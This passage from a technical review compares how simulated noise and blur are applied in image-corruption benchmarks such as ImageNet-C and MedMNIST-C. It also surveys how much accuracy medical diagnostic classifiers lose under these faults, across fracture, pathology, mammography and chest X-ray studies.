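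| Level | Gaussian noise, σ on the 0-to-1 scale | The same σ in grey levels | Shot noise, mean photons in a white pixel | Defocus blur, disc radius in pixels | Gaussian blur, σ in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The software makes the defocus kernel by giving equal weight to every pixel within the given radius of a central point, then softening the rim slightly so that it isn't jagged. It applies the kernel to the red, green and blue channels separately. Each new pixel is roughly the average of 29 old ones at level 1 and 317 at level 5. A disc of radius R has the same variance as a Gaussian with σ = R/2, so the defocus and Gaussian blur settings match at levels 2, 3 and 4. The Gaussian blur is weaker at level 1 and stronger at level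 5.

To simulate shot noise, the software draws each pixel's photon count from a Poisson distribution. At level 5, a white pixel averages 3 photons and a mid-grey pixel averages 1.5. The mid-grey pixel's standard deviation on the 0-to-1 scale is therefore √1.5/3 = 0.41, close to the σ of 0.38 for Gaussian noise at the same level.

These are strong settings for a medical image. Lin and colleagues tested the scaphoid classifier with noise only up to a σ of 6 grey levels, less than a third of the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Clipping also matters more in medical images than in everyday photographs, because X-rays and CT images often have large black areas. At level 5, half of the random draws would push a black pixel below zero, and the software sets those values to zero. The other half brighten the pixel, so its average rises from 0 to about 39 grey levels and black areas turn a speckled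 dark grey.

### MedMNIST-C

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applied the method to a wide range of medical images. Researchers had already built corruption benchmarks for pathology, dermatology and blood microscopy, but they used different metrics, so their results were difficult to compare. MedMNIST-C corrupts the test images of MedMNIST+, a collection of 12 datasets from nine kinds of imaging. All the images are 224 × 224 pixels. The datasets range in size from 546 training images (breast ultrasound) to 165,466 (tissue microscopy).

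Di Salvo and colleagues chose the corruptions for each dataset from the literature on that kind of image. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation, and nearly all get changes in brightness and contrast. A few also get artifacts specific to their image type, such as air bubbles on pathology slides and black corners in dermatoscope images.

| Dataset | Images | Gaussian noise | Other noise | Defocus blur | Other blur | Corruptions in total |
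|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Pathology slides | No | None | Yes | Motion | 11 |
| BloodMNIST | Blood cells | No | None | Yes | Motion | 11 |
| ChestMNIST | Chest X-rays | Yes | Speckle, impulse, shot | No | Gaussian | 13 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | Yes | Speckle, impulse, shot | No | Gaussian | 13 |
| OrganAMNIST, OrganCMNIST, OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT | Yes | Speckle, impulse, shot | No | Gaussian | 13 each |
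| DermaMNIST | Skin lesions | Yes | Speckle, impulse, shot | Yes | Motion, zoom | 15 |
| RetinaMNIST | Fundus photographs | Yes | Speckle | Yes | Motion | 8 |
| TissueMNIST | Tissue microscopy | No | Impulse | No | Gaussian | 8 |
| OCTMNIST | Retinal OCT | No | Speckle | Yes | Motion | 6 |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | No | Speckle | No | Motion | 7 |

Seven datasets get Gaussian noise and five get defocus blur, but only skin and retina get both. The benchmark's average for noise therefore comes from ten datasets and its average for blur from all twelve. If a model does worse on blur than on noise, the reason may be that the blurred tasks are harder. Skin and retina allow a fairer comparison because the noise and the blur fall on the same patients' images. (For the retina, Di Salvo and colleagues are inconsistent about the second blur: their table has motion blur and their text has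 Gaussian blur.)

A dataset's overall score is the average over its corruptions, so it depends on how many of them are noise or blur. Chest X-rays have 13 corruptions, including 4 types of noise and 1 of blur, while pathology slides have 11, including 2 types of blur and no noise. Two classifiers with the same overall score on different datasets may therefore have been tested on quite different mixtures of corruptions.

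Some of MedMNIST-C's choices fit the physics well. Leaving noise out of pathology is reasonable, for example, because slide scanners have plenty of light. Gaussian noise is less convincing for CT, because the standard method alters each pixel independently, whereas real CT noise forms blotches and streaks. Speckle is also a problem, because the software adds it to ultrasound and OCT test images that already contain real speckle. ImageNet-C's method also gives each pixel its own random factor, while a real grain of speckle can cover several pixels. MedMNIST-C has no MRI dataset, so it doesn't test Rician noise.

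Li and colleagues took another approach to segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image. They applied Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur to every kind of image, then added faults specific to each, such as Rician noise for MRI and Poisson noise for CT. Readers can therefore compare noise with blur on the same task throughout, but some combinations, like Gaussian noise on ultrasound, don't correspond to much that happens in a clinic.

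Di Salvo and colleagues set the strength of each corruption separately for each dataset, so level 3 noise on a skin image may have a different σ from level 3 noise on a chest X-ray. Their paper uses brightness as an example, with a setting that might run from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5, but it doesn't list the values for noise or blur. A reader who sees only that a model failed at "defocus, level 4" therefore can't tell from the paper whether the blur was 3 pixels wide or 20. According to the University of Bamberg's *MedMNIST-C* page, the values are in the public code, in a registry of predefined intensities.

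Di Salvo and colleagues also released 183.6 gigabytes of corrupted images, covering every dataset except TissueMNIST, which they left out for lack of space. Users can create the missing images with the released code. The code can also corrupt training images, which they report improves results on the corrupted test sets.

### Corruption error and balanced error

Hendrycks and Dietterich don't score models by raw accuracy on corrupted images, because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity level s, its corruption error is

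CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) ÷ Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where the sums run over the five levels. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, has a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise and 75% for defocus blur. In other words, it makes 80% as many mistakes as AlexNet on the noisy photographs and 75% as many on the defocused ones. The average over all 15 corruptions, called the mean corruption error, is 76.7%.

A model can get a good corruption error simply by being accurate in general. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of the clean photographs and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 starts far ahead. The relative corruption error removes this head start by counting only the errors that the corruption adds:

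relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] ÷ Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

On this measure, ResNet-50 averages 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that ResNet-50's gains in corruption robustness over AlexNet came mostly from better overall accuracy.

Because some diagnoses are much rarer than others in medical datasets, Di Salvo and colleagues replace the error rate with the balanced error, which is 1 minus the balanced accuracy. Writing B for this quantity, they use

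BE(c) = Σₛ B(s, c) ÷ Σₛ B_AlexNet(s, c)

rBE(c) = Σₛ [B(s, c) − B(clean)] ÷ Σₛ [B_AlexNet(s, c) − B_AlexNet(clean)]

They average these ratios over the corruptions in each dataset, then over the 12 datasets. For ChestMNIST, where one X-ray can show several of 14 findings, they also average over the findings.

They tested five networks, each pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then trained for up to 100 passes through clean medical images. They averaged the results over three training runs. Four of the networks are convolutional, meaning they build up their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The fifth, ViT-B, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

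| Network | Clean balanced accuracy | Corrupted balanced accuracy | Points lost | Points lost, as % of AlexNet's | Relative balanced error (rBE) | Balanced error (BE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 122 | 166 | 132 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 129 | 148 | 115 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 92 | 114 | 93 |
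| ViT-B | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 44 | 60 | 76 |

ViT-B is the most robust model in every column that involves corruption. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as AlexNet's, but it loses less than half as many points under corruption. ResNet50 does surprisingly badly, given that it comfortably beats AlexNet on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size may matter, since most of the medical datasets are far smaller than ImageNet.

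VGG16 is an exception because it loses fewer points than AlexNet (14.6 against 15.8) but has a worse relative balanced error (114 against 100). The two measures can disagree because points lost is an average of differences, while relative error is an average of ratios, which can be very large where AlexNet loses almost nothing.

A made-up example with two datasets shows how this happens.

| | Points lost on dataset A | Points lost on dataset B | Average |
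|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2 | 30 | 16 |
| Other network | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| Ratio | 200% | 80% | 140% |

The other network loses 4 points on dataset A, where AlexNet loses 2, and 24 points on dataset B, where AlexNet loses 30. Most people would call it the more robust of the two, but its losses are 200% and 80% of AlexNet's, so it averages 140% and ranks as less robust. The ranking also depends on using AlexNet as the baseline. Measured against a third network that loses 10 points on each dataset, AlexNet would average 160% and the other network 140%, which reverses the order.

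The same thing happens with ResNet50 and DenseNet121. DenseNet121 loses more points of accuracy, but ResNet50 has the worse relative error. ResNet50 loses 22% more points than AlexNet, so its relative error of 166 does not mean that it loses 66% more accuracy.

Measuring degradation by the points of balanced accuracy lost also has a weakness, because the number of classes limits how far balanced accuracy can fall. Random guessing gets 50% on a task with two classes and about 9% on one with 11. If corruption made the images useless, a classifier with 90% balanced accuracy would therefore lose 40 points on the first task and 81 on the second. An average of the two losses would mostly reflect the task with 11 classes.

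Di Salvo and colleagues also break the balanced error down by type of corruption. ViT-B scores 50 for noise and 77 for blur, ResNet50 scores 110 and 123, and DenseNet121 scores 124 and 100. These scores are ratios to AlexNet, so ViT-B's lower score for noise means that its advantage over AlexNet is greater under noise than under blur. It doesn't mean that ViT-B makes fewer errors under noise, because AlexNet might be very bad with noise.

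### How strong should each level be?

ImageNet-C uses fixed parameters, so level 3 noise has a σ of 0.18 for every photograph. This is easy to reproduce, but the level numbers only label these settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the levels as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because it often hides the object altogether. In its tests of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from level 3 and shot noise only from level 4.

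A corruption's strength also does not always rise evenly from one preset level to the next, and sometimes it does not rise at all. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured the strength of preset levels in several families of corruptions. One corruption, "jitter", was practically the same at all five levels on all three measures. Fog increased steadily on two measures but barely changed after level 2 on the third.

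One could instead compare corruptions by their L2 size, the Euclidean length of the change to the image. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports a mean L2 size of 99.3 for Gaussian noise at level 5 of ImageNet-C and 79.8 for Gaussian blur. But L2 size predicts lost accuracy poorly. The framework's own distorted images reduced accuracy more than ImageNet-C did, although their L2 sizes were only 58.8 for noise and 25.6 for blur.

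Severity levels can also be set by eye. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses mild, moderate and strong Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, values chosen so that the images looked about as degraded as those with other faults. Its Gaussian blur has σ = 0.5, 1 and 2 pixels. Going by the parameters alone, the strong noise exceeds level 5 of ImageNet-C, while the strong blur only equals level 2. Visual matching is appealing in medicine because a radiologist could judge which images are still readable. However, the result depends on the viewer, and images that look equally degraded to a person may not be equally hard for a network to classify.

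*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates the matching with the structural similarity index (SSIM). It divides the SSIM range from 0.98 down to 0.50 into five bands, one per severity level. For each type of corruption, the software uses a binary search to find a strength that puts the SSIM in the right band. The researchers used this method to corrupt images from eight kinds of imaging and tested large pretrained models on them.

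With SSIM bands, a given level at least means the same amount of measured change for every corruption. But SSIM treats noise and blur very differently. Within a small window, and leaving aside any change in average brightness, it equals

SSIM = (2s_xy + C) ÷ (s_x² + s_y² + C)

where s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the original and altered pixels, s_xy is their covariance, and C is a constant, normally 58.5 for 8-bit images. In a perfectly flat area, s_x² and s_xy are zero. Adding noise makes s_y² equal to σ², so SSIM falls to C/(σ² + C). With a σ of just 7 grey levels, that is 0.54, which is already in the band for level 5. In an area with a lot of detail, the same noise would barely register.

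| Level | SSIM band | σ needed in a flat area (grey levels) | σ needed in a detailed area (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90–0.98 | 1–3 | 8–19 |
| 2 | 0.80–0.89 | 3–4 | 20–29 |
| 3 | 0.70–0.79 | 4–5 | 29–37 |
| 4 | 0.60–0.69 | 5–6 | 38–47 |
| 5 | 0.50–0.59 | 6–8 | 48–57 |

The last column assumes that the original pixels have a standard deviation of 40 grey levels. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C runs from 20 to 97 grey levels. In a flat area, less noise than the mildest ImageNet-C level is therefore enough to reach the worst SSIM band.

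Blur, by contrast, leaves a flat area unchanged, with an SSIM of 1. If 60% of an image is plain background, that background alone contributes about 0.6 to the average SSIM, and no amount of blur will bring the image down to level 5. Cui and colleagues report that some corruptions never reach the top level, and they cap the number of search steps for this reason. On a smooth image, then, SSIM matching pairs faint noise with severe blur. If a paper found blur more harmful than noise "at the same level", the difference might come only from how the levels were defined.

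Image size complicates all of these methods. YAMLE's settings for images up to 32 pixels wide stop at a noise σ of 0.10 and a defocus radius of 1.5 pixels. "Level 5 noise" can therefore mean a σ of 0.10 in one paper and 0.38 in another. At YAMLE's three lowest defocus levels for these small images, the radius is half a pixel or less, so the disc shrinks to a single pixel and only the softening of its edge causes any blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) report in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their work, that robustness on 32-pixel images didn't predict robustness on larger ones.

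A bigger problem for medical images is that benchmarks usually shrink the image before corrupting it, whereas in a clinic the fault occurs before the image is shrunk. In the earlier fundus camera example, a focus error of one dioptre blurred each point over five pixels. Shrinking that photograph from 2,000 pixels across to 224 reduces the blur to about half a pixel, which is almost invisible. The real camera would need a focus error of more than ten dioptres to blur the small image as much as the mildest defocus in ImageNet-C does.

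Noise behaves similarly. If the software averages pixels when it shrinks this photograph, each new pixel combines about 80 original ones, which reduces independent noise by a factor of about 9. A σ of 0.08 in the small image would therefore correspond to roughly 0.7 in the original, which would make the picture almost unrecognisable. Corrupting the full-size image before shrinking it, with strengths in physical units such as dioptres or radiation dose, would be more realistic. This requires the original files and some knowledge of the equipment, which a collection of ready-made 224-pixel images can't provide.

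### Noisy images and the JPEG format

With the same noise at the same strength, a classifier's accuracy can still depend on how researchers save the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared these files with corrupted images generated in memory and never compressed. On level 5 Gaussian noise, their InceptionV3 network, trained on photographs with added Gaussian noise, correctly classified 57% of the uncompressed images but only 10% of the JPEGs.

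The compressed and uncompressed versions look nearly the same to a person. In one example, the network identified an uncompressed noisy picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence and the compressed copy as a submarine with 52%. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine patterns most heavily. Independent noise contains as much fine pattern as coarse, so compression removes some of its finest grain and changes its texture. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to cope with one very specific noise texture, which the compressed copy no longer had.

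The effect on a network without noise training was much smaller, as these accuracies, averaged over the five severity levels, show.

| Training | Gaussian noise, in memory | Gaussian noise, JPEG | Defocus blur, in memory | Defocus blur, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% | 31.1% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% | 43.4% | 32.9% |

Noise training appears to add 27 points of accuracy on Gaussian noise when the images are tested in memory, but it adds fewer than 4 on the JPEGs. Testing on only one version could therefore make the training look either very effective or barely worthwhile.

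The ordinary network's 9-point fall under defocus blur is harder to explain, because a blurred image has little fine detail for compression to remove. Ford and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to compression, but another difference, perhaps in image resizing, may have contributed.

Ford and colleagues urge researchers to keep the two versions apart when they compare results. In instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* page, ImageNet-C's developers strongly favour the JPEGs, because everyone then tests on exactly the same images. Noise generated in memory differs on every run unless researchers fix the random seed, and different versions of the software may not produce identical blur. CIFAR-10-C, a companion benchmark of tiny photographs, comes as fixed files without JPEG compression, so everyone can test on the same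 images without compression affecting them.

The more realistic version for testing a diagnostic classifier depends on the equipment. X-ray and CT systems often store images without loss, so uncompressed noise suits them. Phone cameras and many slide scanners save JPEGs, which compress the image after noise has entered it. For a skin classifier that receives phone photographs, the compressed noise that Ford and colleagues' network failed on is the more realistic test.

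## How much accuracy do diagnostic classifiers lose?

Published accuracy losses range from less than one percentage point to about fifty, depending on the severity of the noise or blur, the network, and the size of the details needed for diagnosis.

### A scaphoid classifier under blur and noise

Lin and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of the two faults, because they tested one classifier on the same X-rays at six strengths of Gaussian blur and six of Gaussian noise. The classifier is an EfficientNet-B1, a fairly small convolutional network. They took its starting parameters from Yoon and colleagues' scaphoid model and trained it further on 5,286 wrist X-rays from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan.

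The test set has 640 other X-rays, of which 295 show a fracture. Software cropped each one to the scaphoid and resized the crop to 240 × 240 pixels. The researchers then blurred the resized crop or added grey noise to it, so the blur's σ is in pixels of the resized crop, not the original X-ray.

In the table, recall is the classifier's sensitivity to fractures. The last two columns are the whole numbers that reproduce the published precision and recall.

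| Fault | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed fractures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% | 25 | 26 |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 pixels | 90.3% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 33 | 29 |
| Blur, σ = 1.0 | 84.2% | 78.4% | 90.8% | 74 | 27 |
| Blur, σ = 1.5 | 80.8% | 73.0% | 92.5% | 101 | 22 |
| Blur, σ = 2.0 | 76.3% | 68.2% | 90.8% | 125 | 27 |
| Blur, σ = 2.5 | 72.5% | 65.3% | 86.1% | 135 | 41 |
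| Blur, σ = 3.0 | 72.0% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 132 | 47 |
| Noise, σ = 1 grey level | 91.1% | 91.9% | 88.5% | 23 | 34 |
| Noise, σ = 2 | 89.1% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 34 | 36 |
| Noise, σ = 3 | 86.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 48 | 36 |
| Noise, σ = 4 | 84.2% | 79.9% | 87.8% | 65 | 36 |
| Noise, σ = 5 | 81.7% | 76.0% | 88.1% | 82 | 35 |
| Noise, σ = 6 | 77.3% | 70.3% | 88.1% | 110 | 35 |

The strongest blur lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and the strongest noise by 15. A model that labeled every bone intact would score 54% on this test set, and at the strongest blur the classifier keeps a little under half of its advantage over that baseline. The weakest blur adds 11 errors and the weakest noise adds 6, so these losses of a point or two could be partly due to chance.

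The two faults also follow different curves. Most of the damage from blur comes early. Going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1.0 lowers accuracy by six points, while going from 2.5 to 3.0 lowers it by only half a point. The losses from noise grow, from about one point at the first step to more than four at the last. The noise curve shows no sign of flattening in the table, so a σ of 8 or 10 might well have done more harm than any of the blur settings.

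Lin and colleagues also tried coloured noise, with separate random values for the red, green and blue channels. It reduced accuracy less than grey noise of the same strength. At σ = 6, accuracy was 82.2% with coloured noise and 77.3% with grey. They suggest that this may be because the network was trained on purely grey images. A simpler explanation is that the network roughly averages the three channels, which would shrink independent noise by a factor of √3. Coloured noise with σ = 4 should then act like grey noise with σ = 2.3, and its accuracy of 88.9% did fall between the grey results for σ = 2 and σ = 3. At σ = 6, averaging predicts about 85%, which is a few points too high, so it may not fully explain the difference.

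All these results come from one network and one hospital system. The "clean" images had already lost some detail when the software cropped and resized them.

### Noise and blur at equal pixel error

Blur is measured in pixels and noise in grey levels, so the raw table doesn't show which is worse. It is fairer to compare settings that change the pixel values by about the same amount. These can be found from the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), because the typical pixel error in an 8-bit image is 255 ÷ 10^(PSNR/20). A PSNR of 42 decibels, for example, corresponds to an error of about two grey levels.

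| Blur | Typical pixel error | Accuracy | Noise | Typical pixel error | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.0 | 1.9 | 84.2% | σ = 2 | 2.0 | 89.1% | 4.8 points |
| σ = 1.5 | 2.6 | 80.8% | σ = 3 | 3.0 | 86.9% | 6.1 points |
| σ = 2.0 | 3.5 | 76.3% | σ = 4 | 4.0 | 84.2% | 8.0 points |
| σ = 3.0 | 4.6 | 72.0% | σ = 5 | 5.0 | 81.7% | 9.7 points |

In every pair, the classifier makes more errors on the blurred images than on the noisy ones, even though the blurred images are slightly closer to the originals. The smallest difference is 31 errors in 640 images, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

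Another way to compare blur and noise is to match them by accuracy. Blur with σ = 1 and noise with σ = 4 both produce 101 errors, but the noise changes the pixels about twice as much. For this classifier, a grey level of change from blur therefore does roughly twice as much harm as one from noise. This may be because blur concentrates its changes on the details that matter for diagnosis, as in the cracked row of pixels in the first section, where it changed only the pixels that showed the crack.

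Matching by structural similarity (SSIM) gives the same ranking. Images with σ = 2.5 blur and images with σ = 4 noise have similar SSIMs (0.884 and 0.893), but accuracy is 72.5% on the blurred images and 84.2% on the noisy ones.

Lin and colleagues pooled 18,560 altered images, sorted them into 25 groups by SSIM, and found a strong linear relationship between a group's average image quality and the classifier's accuracy. They conclude that PSNR and SSIM reliably predict performance. This is true of the pooled groups, which mix blur, noise, compression and resizing, but much less true of a single clinic whose images all have the same fault. Someone who measured a PSNR of 35 decibels at such a clinic would need to know whether blur or noise had caused it before predicting the accuracy to within ten points.

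Pixel error can be a poor guide to lost accuracy, even between two kinds of noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several networks that diagnose malaria, using 50 images per class that each network had classified correctly before any fault was added. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.02, about five grey levels, even the best network's accuracy fell to 96%. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, the ResNet-18 network still classified every image correctly when 5% of the pixels were affected, although the typical pixel error was at least 28 grey levels, more than five times that of the Gaussian noise. These networks seem to tolerate large errors in a few pixels better than small errors across the whole image.

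### False alarms and missed disease

In the scaphoid study, the extra errors were mostly false alarms. At the strongest blur, the classifier raised 107 more false alarms and missed 21 more fractures than on clean images. At the strongest noise, it raised 85 more false alarms and missed 9 more fractures. With moderate blur (σ = 1.5), its false alarms quadrupled, but it missed 22 fractures, compared with 26 on clean images.

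That combination suggests that blur raised the classifier's fracture scores for both intact and broken bones. The researchers kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout. If the scores did shift upwards, a higher threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy but missed more fractures. The published figures don't include an AUC for the blurred images, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the shift and how much from worse discrimination. Some of it must have come from worse discrimination, because at σ = 3 the classifier had more false alarms and more missed fractures than on clean images, and changing the threshold can't increase both.

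Lin and colleagues describe the model as still clinically robust at detecting fractures, though with more false positives. False positives would make up a larger share of alarms in most clinics than in the test set, where nearly half the patients had a fracture. If only one patient in ten had a fracture and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 58% on clean images and 20% at the strongest blur, meaning four out of five alarms at that blur level would be false. Each false alarm might lead to a needless cast or a further scan.

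Prostate cancer detection shows the opposite pattern. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) digitally degraded pathology slides to test a network that had exceeded 98% accuracy on outside data. The network classifies square patches of tissue, about 150 µm across, as tumour, benign gland or other benign tissue. The six test sets came from four institutions, and each set contained 50,000 tumour patches, 50,000 benign gland patches and 20,000 of other benign tissue. The researchers simulated poor focus with 16 levels of Gaussian blur.

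The network missed 372 tumour patches (0.7%) at the mildest level of blur and 2,476 (4.95%) at the next, though pathologists still found both levels tolerable. Accuracy kept falling as the blur increased. The exact strength of the blur is unclear. The paper gives kernel sizes of 1 and 3 pixels, but a one-pixel-wide kernel would leave an image unchanged, so "size" presumably means something other than the full width.

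These percentages aren't directly comparable with the scaphoid results. The researchers kept only patches that the network classified correctly when sharp, so blur could only add errors. On an ordinary test set, blur also corrects a few mistakes by chance, so the net loss is smaller.

Poor focus mainly made the network miss tumour rather than raise false alarms. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues consider this the more dangerous error because the model "fails silently". A pathologist would normally check an area that the software had flagged by mistake, but might never look closely at one it had classified as benign. Most tumours cover many patches, and the network would usually flag some of them, so missing 5% of tumour patches doesn't mean missing 5% of cancers. However, the misses fell mostly on patches with one tumour gland or less, and on well-differentiated tumours, which look much like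 normal tissue. Cancers that cover only a few patches are therefore the most likely to be missed.

In mammography, noise also seems to cause more missed cancers. *Quantum-SpinalNet* reports that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 lowered sensitivity from 94.1% to 90.9% and specificity from 92.7% to 91.6%. The share of cancers missed therefore rose by about half, while the share of healthy cases flagged rose by about 15%. Because cancer is rare in screening, the noise would still add more false alarms than missed cancers. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, it would cause about 11 extra false alarms and 0.16 extra missed cancers per 1,000 women screened.

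Two other studies tested blur alone, and both simulated it. Neither used photographs that were really out of focus.

In *Network Visualization and Pyramidal Feature Comparison for Ablative Treatability Classification*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2021) tested a network that classifies photographs of the cervix by whether a patient's precancerous tissue can be destroyed with a heated probe or the patient needs a referral. The photographs were up to 1,200 pixels on their longer side. Blurring them with a Gaussian filter 19 pixels wide reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 67.2%, and a filter 49 pixels wide reduced it to 36.3%. If the researchers used the default setting in OpenCV, a common image-processing library, these filters have a σ of about 3 and 8 pixels.

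About 71% of the women in the full dataset were treatable, so a model that called everyone treatable would be more accurate than the network at either level of blur. At 36.3% accuracy, the network was probably calling most blurred photographs "not treatable". Even if every correct answer had been for a treatable woman, it would have wrongly referred about half of the treatable women. Unnecessary referrals can be a serious problem where specialists are scarce.

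Pan, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning-Based Immunofluorescence Classification of Kidney Disease*, used microscope images of kidney tissue stained with fluorescent antibodies. Their network combines seven images per patient to choose among four kidney diseases. On 319 test patients, Gaussian blur of unstated strength lowered its accuracy from 97% to 91%. The network recognised 98% of patients with IgA nephropathy, the most common of the four diseases, from sharp images and 87% from blurred ones, a loss of about 14 patients. Blur also shifted the errors towards membranous nephropathy, raising the number of patients wrongly diagnosed with it from about 3 to 14. Blur may well have made one disease look like the other, though the published figures don't show which patients the network confused.

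The direction of error therefore varies with the task, but each of these studies also used a different network, and the kind of fault matters too. When Lin and colleagues strengthened the local contrast of their X-rays, the scaphoid classifier made the opposite mistake. At the strongest setting it missed 46% of fractures, and its precision rose slightly above its level on clean images. A developer would have to measure the direction of error for each combination of classifier and fault.

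### A brain tumour classifier that tolerated noise

*Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* (Reddy, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a far smaller loss from noise. Its network sorts MRI scans into 14 kinds of lesion, mostly tumours, plus normal tissue. It classified 99.2% of 508 test images correctly. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 lowered this to 99.0%, and noise with σ = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, lowered it to 98.4%. The network apparently lost less than one point at about four times the noise level that lowered the scaphoid classifier's accuracy by 15 points (6 grey levels).

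One possible reason is that the noise was weaker than it looks. Before an image enters the network, software normalises it by subtracting an average value and dividing by a standard deviation, about 0.225 for the ImageNet settings that Reddy and colleagues used. They don't say whether they added the test noise before or after this step. If they added it afterwards, a σ of 0.1 would equal only about 6 grey levels in the original image, the same as the strongest noise in the scaphoid study. Their training procedure adds noise before normalising, so 25 grey levels is more likely. Even at 6, the two results would be 14 points apart, so scaling can't explain the whole difference.

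Another possible explanation is the size of the features that matter. A scaphoid fracture can be a line a pixel or two wide, while a brain tumour often covers hundreds of pixels. A neural network that averages over a large area cancels most of the independent noise in it. Both teams also tested reduced resolution, and their results give some direct evidence for this explanation. Reddy and colleagues halved the resolution of their scans, enlarged them again and lost no accuracy. Lin and colleagues shrank whole wrist X-rays from 1,000–1,600 pixels wide to 600, roughly half, before cropping them, and accuracy fell by ten points. Evidently, only the scaphoid network relied on the finest detail in its images.

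The networks' training also differed. The brain tumour network's training included noisy images, while Lin and colleagues list no added noise in the settings for their network. But the training noise had a σ of only 0.005, a twentieth of the strongest test noise, and is unlikely to explain why the brain tumour network was so tolerant. Its training also included random crops, changes of brightness, erased patches and blends of two images, any of which could have helped.

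The last difference is how easy the images are to classify. A network that classifies 99.2% of images correctly has few borderline cases that noise could cause it to misclassify. Noise doubled the brain tumour network's errors, from 4 to 8, and nearly tripled the scaphoid network's, from 51 to 145. The contrast between the two is much smaller in these terms, although 4 errors are too few for a reliable ratio. The brain tumour test set may also have been unusually easy, since the same network scored only 96.9% on its validation images. The researchers removed duplicate scans only when the files matched exactly, so near-copies of training images could have remained in the test set, and a network will often recognise these despite considerable noise.

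These two studies can't separate the four explanations because they differ in all four factors. The resolution tests support feature size as the explanation, but those results could also reflect an easy dataset. Separating the explanations would require testing one network architecture, trained the same way, on several diagnoses with the same noise.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of convolutional network to tell pairs of chest conditions apart on X-rays, and averaged the results over the three. They tested simulated shot noise and Gaussian noise separately, each at strengths from 1 to 10. They used the same image scaling and training recipe for every pair, so neither can explain differences between pairs.

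Those differences were large. For pneumothorax (air around the lung) against atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the AUC on clean images was 0.737. The strongest shot noise lowered it by 0.355, and the strongest Gaussian noise by only 0.123. For effusion (fluid around the lung) against oedema (fluid within it), the clean AUC was 0.740, but Gaussian noise did more harm, lowering it by 0.462. The two tasks responded very differently to the same noise despite having nearly equal clean AUCs, so clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to robustness. Robustness also depends on what the network has to detect.

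The absolute losses are a poor guide to clinical performance because the tested noise was so strong. At strength 10, the shot noise corresponds to 10 photons in a white pixel, and the Gaussian noise has a σ equal to the whole range from black to white. Jiu and colleagues call the highest settings stress tests, but even their weakest Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.1, is four times as strong as the strongest in the scaphoid study. The averages that Jiu and colleagues report also imply that noise reduced the networks to about chance on three pairs of conditions that look clearly different, although they conclude that the networks stayed well above chance. The clean AUCs of those pairs average 0.731, and subtracting the reported losses of 0.212 for shot noise and 0.230 for Gaussian noise leaves about 0.52 and 0.50.

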